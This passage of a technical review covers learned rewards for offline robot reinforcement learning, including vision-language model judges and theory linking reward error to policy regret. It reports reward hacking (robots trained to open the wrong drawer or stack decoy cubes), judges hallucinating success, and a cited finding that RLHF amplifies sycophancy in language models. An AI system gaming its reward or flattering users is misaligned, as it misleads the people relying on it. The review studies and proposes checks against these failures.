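Changing the data can help. Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a safety cost from 16 datasets of simulated robot tasks, then trained ATAC with no other safety measure. ATAC stayed within the permitted cost on nine tasks, while the best specialised algorithm for each task did so on seven. It earned less reward than the specialised algorithm on 11 of the 16. A designer could similarly delete examples of behaviour that a similarity reward is known to overrate, though nobody has tested this in the work described here.

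### Low average error and a bad policy

A policy trained on a wrong reward can still be good. Training on a reward that is accurate on average can also produce a bad policy, which Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Regret is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best policy's, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

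Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 frames of a walking robot. In 9,990 of them the robot is walking, which has a true reward of 0.9 and a learned reward of 0.91. In the other ten it is slumped against a wall, which has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1. The average error is

(9,990 × 0.01 + 10 × 1) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.011.

Although the error is small, the learned reward gives 1 per step for staying slumped and only 0.91 for walking. So the best policy for the learned reward is to stay against the wall, which has a regret of 1.

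Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every action in every state. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition. The average error, as a fraction of the range of true rewards, must be below

(1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns ÷ range of rewards) × p × L,

where p is the share of the data taken up by the rarest combination of state and action, and L is the permitted regret. Returns can vary at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much as rewards, so everything before p comes to at most 0.71. With a million equally common combinations and a permitted regret of 0.1, the error would have to be below 0.00000007. The formula is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it by much.

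Their negative result starts from a fixed limit on the error, such as 1 per cent. Suppose a bad policy visits only states and actions that together make up less than 1 per cent of the data. A learned reward can then give the maximum there, be correct everywhere else and still meet the limit. If there are more than 100 bad policies with no states and actions in common, no dataset is safe, because the states and actions of at least one policy must make up less than 1 per cent of it.

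Many methods add regularisation, usually a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that, with full coverage and a small enough error, the resulting policy has lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already the best under the true reward and the penalty. However, for any fixed penalty weight, training can still produce a very bad policy if the data contain little enough of the worst possible behaviour. They prove a similar result for language models trained on human preferences with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

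These are all worst-case results. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one harmful reward function meets the error limit, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how much these mismatches explain failures in practice.

### What the theorems imply for cosines

Neither paper tested rewards computed from embeddings, so applying their results to such rewards is an inference. The negative result without regularisation probably still applies, because it only requires the bad policy's path to receive the highest ordinary reward, which a false positive can provide. The result with regularisation applies less directly, because its proof lets the learned reward on the bad path be as high as necessary, whereas a cosine cannot exceed 1. A large enough regularisation penalty could outweigh any false positive, but it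 would also keep the policy close to the reference behaviour.

Whether pessimism helps in the example of the slumped robot depends on where the ten frames come from. If they come from ten recordings in which the robot gets up at once, no recorded action keeps it against the wall, so a pessimistic algorithm has little evidence that the robot can stay there. If they come from one recording of a robot that stays slumped for ten frames, IQL can learn from the recorded actions that staying is possible. At γ = 0.99, it would then value staying at up to 100, compared with 91 for walking. A policy trained inside a world model could learn to stay slumped in either case.

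### A control for similarity rewards

Li and colleagues recommend testing offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one. The same control would work for a similarity reward. The designer trains one policy on the cosine similarities, another on zeros and a third on random rewards, all with the same recordings and algorithm. The similarity reward's contribution is only the improvement over the better of the two controls. If the policy trained on cosine similarities scores 60 and the better control scores 55, the reward has contributed 5 points.

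Only the reward should differ between runs. Removing the falls from Hopper's medium-replay recordings lowered IQL's score by 55 points, far more than most changes of reward would. Terminal flags that came with the recordings should therefore be the same in every run, and each run should get the same amount of tuning. If the designer used the similarity score to set some flags, those flags are part of the reward and should be left out of the control runs.

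The designer can create the random rewards by shuffling the cosines among the frames. This keeps their average and spread the same, which matters because IQL and TD3+BC are sensitive to changes in them. Zero rewards are a poor control for TD3+BC because it divides by the average size of Q, which would then magnify small random errors.

A similarity reward can be correct and still not improve the score. On HalfCheetah's expert recordings, IQL scored only four points higher with the true reward than with all rewards set to zero, so no similarity reward could have had much effect. The control is more informative on recordings of mixed quality.

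Mazzaglia and colleagues ran neither this control nor behavioural cloning in the GenRL experiments. Their score of 0 is the performance of an agent that acts at random, which is usually easier to beat than an agent trained on recordings with random rewards. The closest substitute for the control is GenRL without its aligner, which did far worse on the same recordings, so GenRL's result seems to depend on the instruction.

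There is no such evidence for IQL. On Walker's standing, walking and running tasks, it scored 0.67, 0.41 and 0.24 with the image reward, and 0.66, 0.40 and 0.29 with the video reward. The scores could be this similar because the reward had little influence, or because the two encoders are about equally good. A run with every reward set to zero would help show which explanation is right.

The main comparison in RLZero, by Sikchi and colleagues, also lacks a policy trained on zero or random rewards. Its win rates compare each method with TD3 trained on the image reward, but do not measure whether TD3 learned anything from that reward. Adding the control would take little compute, because a policy trained on zeros does not depend on the instruction. Training one such policy for each simulated body, with a few repeats to allow for chance, would cover all 25 instructions.

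## Asking a model to judge instead of measuring similarity

If a similarity reward works no better than setting every reward to zero, a designer can label the same recordings in other ways. A classifier can learn from people's descriptions what carrying out an instruction looks like, or a generative vision-language model can compare or score the recorded images. Three studies compared generative models with CLIP rewards on the same offline data. The generative models usually did better, by 2 to 91 percentage points.

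### A classifier that compares two images

In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier called LOReL, before anyone had used CLIP as a reward. LOReL takes an episode's first image, the current image and an instruction. The reward is its estimate of the probability that the change between the images carries out the instruction.

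LOReL trains a classifier on recordings with written descriptions. Nair and colleagues assume that each description fits the change from the first frame to the last, even if the movements in between are clumsy. For mismatched examples, they pair a description with images from a recording that has a different description, or with its own recording's two images in reverse order. The reversed pairs train the classifier to distinguish opening a drawer from closing it.

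For a test on a real robot arm, online workers wrote two descriptions for each of 3,000 episodes. The episodes came from agents that were still learning and often achieved nothing. A planner used a video-prediction network, trained on the same episodes, to find actions whose predicted outcome had a high reward. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials.

| Task | LOReL | Without reversed pairs |
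|---|---|---|
| Opening the left drawer | 9 | 3 |
| Opening the right drawer | 4 | 0 |
| Moving a stapler | 5 | 0 |
| Reaching a marker | 7 | 7 |
| Reaching the cabinet | 8 | 8 |

The reversed pairs made no difference to reaching, but the robot mostly failed to move objects without them.

In simulation, LOReL completed 56 per cent of trials on a table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. Ma, Liang and colleagues later tested LIV on what appears to be the same table, and it completed 55.2 per cent after adaptation. The planners may have differed, but it seems that a similarity reward can match a classifier once it has learned from similar descriptions.

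When volunteers reworded the instructions creatively, LOReL's success fell from 56 to 46 per cent. Without a pretrained sentence encoder, it fell from 40 to 21 per cent. LOReL also cannot judge whether the robot followed an instruction such as "close the drawer slowly", because two images do not show how the robot got from one to the other.

### Preferences between pairs of images

A generative vision-language model can replace the human annotators. Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, show the model two recorded images and the task description. One query asks it to describe and compare the images, and another asks which is better or whether there is no difference. They discard the undecided pairs and train a reward network r on the rest, using

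P(image 1 is better) = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁)).

If r₁ is 1 higher than r₀, the probability is 0.73, and if it is 3 higher, the probability is 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so the preferences do not determine the constant in the reward. The designer still has to choose that constant if episodes can end early. The network then labels the whole dataset with rewards for IQL.

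Venkataraman and colleagues also trained IQL on a constant reward, which serves the same purpose as the zero-reward control. The drawer and football rows show success rates, and the other rows show true returns, where higher is better. "Random" recordings come from random actions and "medium" ones from a partly trained agent.

| Task and recordings | True reward | Preferences | CLIP | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
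| Open drawer, random | 99% | 91% | 0% | 19% |
| Open drawer, medium | 95% | 85% | 24% | 84% |
| Football, random | 30% | 23% | 15% | 11% |
| Football, medium | 19% | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| CartPole, random | −94 | −213 | −2,672 | −2,538 |
| CartPole, medium | −99 | −145 | −270 | −237 |
| Straighten rope, random | 20.9 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 8.7 |
| Straighten rope, medium | 14.3 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 14.2 |

Preferences helped most on random recordings, where copying the data achieves little. On medium recordings, they clearly beat the constant only in CartPole. On expert recordings, the reward hardly mattered, except that CLIP did worse at football.

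On the medium drawer recordings, IQL with CLIP rewards scored 24 per cent, while behavioural cloning scored 88 per cent. If the cosines had only varied too little, IQL would have stayed close to behavioural cloning, so the low score suggests that they rewarded the wrong actions.

Venkataraman and colleagues reused the preferences in these simulations from earlier work on online reinforcement learning, where they came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model. To study the effect of errors, they also reversed some preferences in a correct set. With a quarter reversed, IQL trained on random recordings still opened the drawer in 99 per cent of trials, but IQL trained on medium recordings did so in only 52 per cent. With half reversed, the preferences contain no information about the task, yet the policy trained on random recordings still succeeded in 51 per cent of trials. When the errors fell mainly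 on pairs of similar states, where vision-language models tend to make them, success dropped to 0 and 2 per cent.

In a real-world test, a robot pulled a sleeve up an arm. The dataset had 485 recordings with 26,158 steps, including failures, and GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of images. On a robot arm that stood in for a person's, the resulting policy covered 83 per cent of the arm's length, compared with 32 per cent for an imitation policy. On a manikin, both covered about 90 per cent. The test did not include a CLIP policy.

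GPT-4o sometimes failed to detect the robot's grip on the garment and described the person as already dressed. It once reported a hanger that was not there. It was also unreliable when comparing frames recorded close together, so Venkataraman and colleagues compared only frames separated by a minimum number of steps.

### Preferences without a reward

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, train the policy directly on the preferences. In their method, PLARE, Gemini compares two short stretches of recording, each represented by three frames. The policy's score for a stretch is

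α × (log π(a₀|s₀) + γ log π(a₁|s₁) + γ² log π(a₂|s₂) + …),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action and α is a scaling constant. Training raises the score of the preferred stretch relative to the other one. This leaves no reward function to hack, but the policy still learns from the judge's mistakes.

PLARE was tested on four simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of attempts, about half of which were successful. Gemini made 10,000 comparisons in about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each. Between 19 and 31 per cent of its preferences were wrong, depending on the task.

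| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 51.9% |
| IQL, video similarity (RoboCLIP) | 50.0% |
| IQL, CLIP similarity | 59.5% |
| IQL, reward network trained on preferences | 61.7% |
| PLARE | 70.0% |
| PLARE's training method, correct preferences | 78.3% |

With IQL, the preference reward beat CLIP by only two points, well within the variation between runs. PLARE used the same preferences, so most of its lead over CLIP came from how it learned from them. That lead may be somewhat inflated, because Luu and colleagues chose a regularisation setting for each task using the true success rate. CLIP did much better here than on Venkataraman and colleagues' drawer recordings, and beat behavioural cloning by nearly eight points.

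On a real robot, the CLIP reward failed completely at picking up a banana and opening a drawer, while PLARE had the highest success rates. The drawer result may be unfair to CLIP. The published instructions list CLIP's sentence for that task as "the door of the safe is opened", so unless this is a misprint, CLIP was scoring the wrong task. The wording also differed between methods in simulation, where CLIP received descriptions of the finished state, such as "the green cube is in the hole", and Gemini received aims, such as "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole".

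### A score for every step

Comparisons show only which of two images or clips is better, but a model can also score each step. In *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Luu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro scores the steps of simulated household tasks in groups of eight. It receives the images joined into one picture, the actions as text and the instruction. It first analyses how the actions affect the task, then scores each action from 0 to 10 in response to a further query.

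The dataset had 73,000 recordings. Lee and colleagues used IQL to train a policy on the scores plus a reward of 1 at the end of each recording, then tested the policy on 100 tasks with one to six parts. From the starting positions in the data, it completed 1.12 to 3.15 times as much of the tasks as policies trained on three similarity rewards, one of them from CLIP.

The similarity rewards apparently did not include the extra reward at the end. Adding it improved the judge's results by a factor of 1.14 on average, about as much as the judge's lead over the best similarity reward. Without it, Gemini's scores may have been no better than that similarity reward.

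Lee and colleagues also measured how well three models recognised completed tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right for 93.4 per cent of 500 recordings and took 26.6 seconds, apparently per recording. At that speed, scoring all 73,000 recordings one after another would take about 22 days. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash took 17 seconds but was right only 74.2 per cent of the time. Since the recordings in this dataset all show completed tasks, the test is probably a poor measure of false positives.

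### Failures that score full marks

False positives occur even with a model trained for robotics. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which scored videos from 1 to 5. The model gave a 5 to a robot that was told to pull out a drawer but missed the handle and left the drawer closed. When the robot did open the drawer, the model gave it a 2. It also gave a 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down.

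When asked to describe the video of the closed drawer, the model wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled, apparently because that is how such videos usually go. A similarity reward can also overrate a gripper near a closed drawer, but it comes with no description that would reveal the mistake.

Robot datasets contain few failures from which a judge could learn, because most of them record successful demonstrations. RoboReward creates failures from successes in two ways:

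- Keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure for "clean the pot".
- Keep the instruction and cut the video short, so that the task is unfinished.

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini analysed the videos and checked the new examples. With human-scored robot trials added, the training set had 45,072 examples, and people verified another 2,831 for testing. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the training set.

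The test covered 22 models released up to December 2025. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an error of 0.91. For the smaller RoboReward model, leaving out the created failures raised the error from 0.85 to 1.45.

In online training on a real robot, rewards from the larger RoboReward model raised success at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 per cent. Success reached 45 per cent with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 90 per cent with human rewards. Placing the monkey was harder, with success rates of 50 per cent for RoboReward, 10 per cent for Gemini and 75 per cent for human rewards.

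### The same video, a different sentence

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* tests judges on 2,390 cases from RoboReward's test set, with 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions. Scores are contradictory if a judge gives the same video a 1 or 2 for one paraphrase and a 4 or 5 for another. When the paraphrases reworded actions as goals or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores on 60.7 per cent of the videos, GPT-5.1 on 30.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.4 per cent. The RoboReward models did so on 8.6 and 11.4 per cent, though they had the advantage of training on recordings from the same sources. Within a model family, larger models tended to be less consistent.

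Consistency mattered when the judges had to pick the best of 20 recordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both had an average error of 0.97. But the recordings Claude picked had an average true score of 3.98, while Gemini's picks averaged 3.22, barely above the 3.16 expected from random choice.

Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduced the contradictions but required more queries. Another remedy is to add a penalty during training when scores for paraphrases differ. With this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave contradictory scores for 5.7 per cent of videos, down from 20.0 per cent. Much of the improvement probably came from training on the correct scores, since the RoboReward model of the same size reached 8.6 per cent without the penalty.

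A designer who labels every recording with the same wording of the instruction will not see these contradictions. Scoring a small sample with several paraphrases would reveal them.

### Rewriting the instruction

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes an agent trained online to put a nut on a peg, with Qwen3-VL judging whether it had succeeded. The judge's reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The judge often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

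The proposed remedy, Demo2Reward, searches for a better instruction before training starts. It cuts a few successful demonstrations short at every step, which produces many unfinished clips and some finished ones. Another vision-language model sees examples of the judge's mistakes and suggests a new wording, which replaces the old one if it scores higher on

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

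For a task with a can, the original instruction led the judge to accept every finished clip but also 26.1 per cent of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The best new instruction led it to accept none of the unfinished clips but only 68.8 per cent of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything would score 1.000. The search rarely recovers from such an instruction, so it runs several times from different starting points.

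Some of the new instructions worked despite being inaccurate, such as one that described a blue stick as red because the judge identified it as red. The zero false-positive rate applies to the demonstrations used in the search, which contain no dropped cans or wrong objects, so the judge might still accept such failures. Losing nearly a third of the successes could also hurt training when an offline dataset has few of them.

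### Training on mismatched instructions

In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) also create failures by changing instructions, but they use these failures to train a reward for actions, entirely offline. Their dataset contains only successful demonstrations, and the policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

CounterAlign trains two discriminators, networks that estimate the probability that an example is genuine. D₁ learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. D₂ learns whether an instruction and a short sequence of actions belong together. Its mismatches pair a recorded image with an instruction or actions from elsewhere in the dataset, chosen to be similar enough to be hard but not so similar that they might be correct. If both the instruction and the actions are replaced, the new pair may happen to match,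 so training treats these examples as a mixture of matches and mismatches. The reward is

(1 − w) log D₁ + w log D₂,

where w sets the balance. If D₂ is 0.9, its logarithm is −0.1, and if D₂ is 0.1, it is −2.3, so a clear mismatch lowers the reward sharply. IQL then uses these rewards to weight the expert's actions.

The main test changes simulated tasks after training. The table compares CounterAlign with π0.5, a strong imitation-trained policy, using published success rates averaged over four groups of tasks.

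| Change | π0.5 | CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of objects | 27% | 41% |
| Task | 25% | 41% |
| Wording of the instruction | 95% | 97% |
| Objects | 86% | 81% |

The gains came where the policy could not succeed by repeating recorded movements. The test did not include a policy trained on a similarity reward, so it does not show which kind of reward is better.

### Cost and kinds of error

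| Approach | Cost of labelling | Human input beyond the instruction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | About 5 milliseconds per frame | None | High score for the right objects in the wrong state |
| LOReL | One pass through a classifier per frame | Descriptions of the recordings | Cannot judge how a task was done |
| Preferences | About 3.6 seconds per comparison | None | Wrong choice between similar images |
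| Step scores | About 27 seconds per recording | None | Reports an event that did not happen |
| CounterAlign | One pass through two discriminators per step | Successful demonstrations with instructions | May treat a valid pairing as a mismatch |

The number of queries needed for step scores grows with the dataset. Scoring a million steps in groups of eight would take 250,000 queries. Preferences scale better because a few thousand comparisons can train a network that labels everything else. But each new instruction requires new comparisons. At ten hours per instruction, the comparisons for 25 instructions would take 250 hours if run one after another, while CLIP would need only 25 new text embeddings. LOReL and CounterAlign can score new instructions without retraining, but their training data limit which ones they can score reliably.

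Creative rewording lowered LOReL's success rate by ten points, and paraphrasing led models that judge whole videos to give contradictory judgments. CounterAlign, however, still succeeded in 97 per cent of trials with reworded instructions. A sentence that suits one method may not suit another, as PLARE's separate instructions for CLIP and Gemini show, so a fair comparison should try several sentences for each method.

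Because the methods make different mistakes, a designer could use them together. CLIP could score every frame, and a generative model could check only the recordings with the highest cosines, where a false positive would do the most harm. Checking 200 recordings at 27 seconds each would take an hour and a half. A person would still need to check the recordings that the generative model rejects, since the model can also give a low score to an open drawer.

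## Robots that open the wrong drawer

Designers usually trust a reward if it scores successes above failures and the robot succeeds more often after training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that passed both tests but also trained a robot to open the wrong drawer. The paper calls an episode a wrong-object failure when the robot performs the requested action on an object that the instruction does not name.

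The experiments used online training, and each run of the main experiments collected 5,040 new episodes in a simulator, so the success rates do not apply to offline learning. The explanation may still apply, because it depends only on how the reward scores episodes that exist before training starts.

### Two trained judges and one similarity reward

Most of the results concern Robometer, a judge built from the generative model Qwen3-VL. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For each frame, it estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that it is complete. In some training examples, they paired a recording with the instruction for a different task and labeled the progress as zero, to teach the model not to reward a robot for doing the wrong task well.

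Liang and colleagues found that another trained reward model, RoboReward, often gave the highest score to a robot that picked up the wrong object. They also tested Robometer offline by training IQL on a mixture of expert and clumsy demonstrations of two tasks. On average, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. They reported only the best checkpoint for each reward, and the success rates do not show what the robot did when it failed.

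Luo and colleagues' reward was Robometer's estimate, at the end of an episode, that the task was complete. They also tested RoboReward-8B and one similarity reward, LIV, which was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the last frame and the instruction. They tested LIV only in a separate set of runs with a more restricted form of training.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

The instruction was "open the middle drawer", and the drawer above it started partly open. An episode counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

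After learning the task by imitation, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, after further training with PPO.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
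| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The reward in the last row was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer was open. Wrong-object failures changed by 1.6 points in that row, which is within the margin of error. Every row had the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of training, so the learned rewards caused the increase.

The published recipe rewards progress at every step and treats the episode as over once Robometer's success estimate passes 0.6. On drawer episodes from the restricted runs, the estimate passed this threshold in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes. Using such a test to label offline recordings would therefore mark many wrong-drawer episodes as completed tasks.

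Luo and colleagues repeated the Robometer experiment with a second starting policy and compared the same test episodes before and after training. Over five runs, 302 episodes that had failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Most of the new wrong-object failures thus came from episodes in which the robot had already failed in another way.

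They also ran policies from the first experiment on a real robot arm, without training them further. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Policies trained on the Robometer reward had a wrong-object failure rate 14.2 points higher than those trained on true completion, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25 points. The size of the effect is uncertain, but all three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on true completion.

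### What the overall accuracy hid

A common measure of a reward's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring would give 0.5. Robometer reached 0.850 on the first starting policy's episodes, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, against which the AUROC was 0.914. So

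(72 ÷ 424) × 0.539 + (352 ÷ 424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

Robometer's scores reflected the action but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues rescored stored episodes with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", however, episodes that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Subtracting the "open the top drawer" score from the score for the correct instruction, much as other methods subtract the similarity to an opposite sentence, lowered the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures to 0.19.

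### The reweighting rule

A simple model of training explains why both outcomes became more common. Let π₀(e) be the probability that the starting policy produces episode e, π(e) the probability under the new policy, and r(e) the episode's reward. Training maximises

average of r(e) − β × average of log(π(e) ÷ π₀(e)),

where both averages are over the new policy's episodes. The second average is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A small β makes moving cheap and so means strong optimisation, the reverse of β in IQL.

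The two terms combine into

β × average of log(π₀(e) exp(r(e)/β) ÷ π(e)).

Let Z be the sum of π₀(e) exp(r(e)/β) over all episodes. Dividing each term by Z gives a probability distribution, π*(e) = π₀(e) exp(r(e)/β) ÷ Z. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same result for language models.

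Adding up all the episodes with the same outcome gives the rule

p(outcome) ∝ p₀(outcome) × E[exp(r/β)],

where p₀ is the outcome's share before training and E is the average over the starting policy's episodes with that outcome.

Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. Suppose that every episode gets exactly the average reward for its outcome, and that β = 1.

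| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(reward) | Share × exp(reward) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.33 | 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 58% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, even though Robometer scores successes slightly higher, while other failures become less common. If optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs.

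In this simplified example, wrong-object failures would become more common until the policy's average reward reached 0.61, after which only successes would. The real policies stopped at about 0.46. Real scores also vary within each outcome, and the highest scores matter most under strong optimisation. In the experiment with the second starting policy, 13 of the 16 episodes that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. More training could therefore lower the success rate instead of eliminating these failures.

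The rule describes a policy that only changes how often it does things it can already do. Luo and colleagues applied it to the 512 episodes of the first starting policy, with β chosen to match the reward gained in training. The rule predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. They may have differed from the prediction because training also produced new behaviour.

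### A cube in the preferred position

In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half stacking the target and half the decoy. It chose between the cubes mainly by position, so a preference for one position would replace stacks of one cube with stacks of the other. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of wrong and correct stacks, rather than between wrong stacks and the average episode.

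Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. When that position held a near-red decoy, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase, and the share of episodes with wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent. Training on the true reward eliminated wrong stacks.

When the two cubes were swapped, training with Robometer also eliminated the wrong stacks, as predicted. It did the same in a third test, which used both near-red and blue decoys. A designer who had tested only the swapped arrangement might have concluded that Robometer could tell the two reds apart.

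### The runs with LIV

In the restricted runs, training did not change the network that turns random noise into the robot's actions and could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of noise. The table counts the runs in which wrong-object failures clearly increased.

| Task | Robometer | LIV |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 5 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Stacking, blue decoy | 0 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

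With the blue decoy, LIV training raised wrong stacks from 28 to 69 per cent over the four runs and lowered success from 32 to 6 per cent. The average cosine rose only from about −0.170 to −0.163. Training on the true reward raised success to 88 per cent, but the cosine fell to about −0.177. The similarity reward was therefore very slightly higher for the wrong behaviour. This was ordinary reward hacking, and measuring success would have revealed it.

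Training with LIV did not increase wrong-object failures in the drawer task, but the policy did not learn the task either. In four of the six runs, the cosine similarity rose by about 0.022 with no clear gain in success. In Robometer's restricted drawer runs, wrong-object failures rose from 18 to 83 per cent and success fell from 19 to 7 per cent. Cases where success rose along with wrong-object failures, hiding the fault, occurred mainly with the trained judges.

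### A check before training

The reweighting rule leads to a check that a designer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they would replace.

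In the drawer task, wrong-object failures could replace any other episode, so they are compared with the overall average. In the stacking task, they are compared with correct stacks.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object average | Comparison average | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
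| Drawer, published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Stacking, decoy in preferred position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in preferred position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |

The check was correct in all nine experiments where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It needed between 120 and 512 labelled episodes. On videos of the real robot before PPO, Robometer scored wrong-object failures 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too.

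Choosing the comparison takes judgement. In the last row of the table, the overall average was 0.34, so comparing wrong stacks with all episodes would have wrongly predicted an increase. The designer also has to know which kind of failure to look for. Because the check compares averages, it may miss a few very high scores that matter under strong optimisation. The evidence comes from only two tasks.

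### Putting the other objects back

Weaker optimisation only slows the increase in wrong-object failures, so Luo and colleagues changed the reward. After each episode, they used the simulator's saved states to put every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position. They then re-rendered the frames and scored them with the same Robometer model. An episode in which the robot had opened only the upper drawer now showed the middle drawer closed and the upper drawer unmoved.

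This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed near 0.61. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, the robot stopped building wrong stacks and its success rate rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies.

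Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. A simpler rule, which removed the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, also failed. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had moved another drawer that far, and training with this rule reduced successes to 25.

The repair needs no success or failure labels, but it needs a list of the objects the instruction names and a simulator that can restore earlier states. It also hides side effects, because a robot that opens both drawers can still earn the full reward. Designers of offline rewards could use it on simulated recordings that include the simulator's full state, but not on ordinary robot video.

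Better training data might reduce the need for such repairs. Luo and colleagues recommend mismatched examples that show the same action on another object in the scene.

### Checking a recorded dataset

Luo and colleagues used an offline imitation step weighted by Robometer's scores while preparing their second starting policy, and wrong-object failures rose from 1 to 7 in 32 episodes. The sample is small and there is no comparison against the true reward, but the change is in the direction the rule predicts.

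The full check could also be used on a fixed dataset, though this is an inference from the online results. The recordings would replace the starting policy's episodes. A designer would label a random sample of them by outcome and compute each one's return from the similarity reward, with the same scaling and ending rule as in training. The average return for each outcome would then show which outcomes the reward favours. The labels do not depend on the reward, so the designer can reuse them to compare encoders and sentences.

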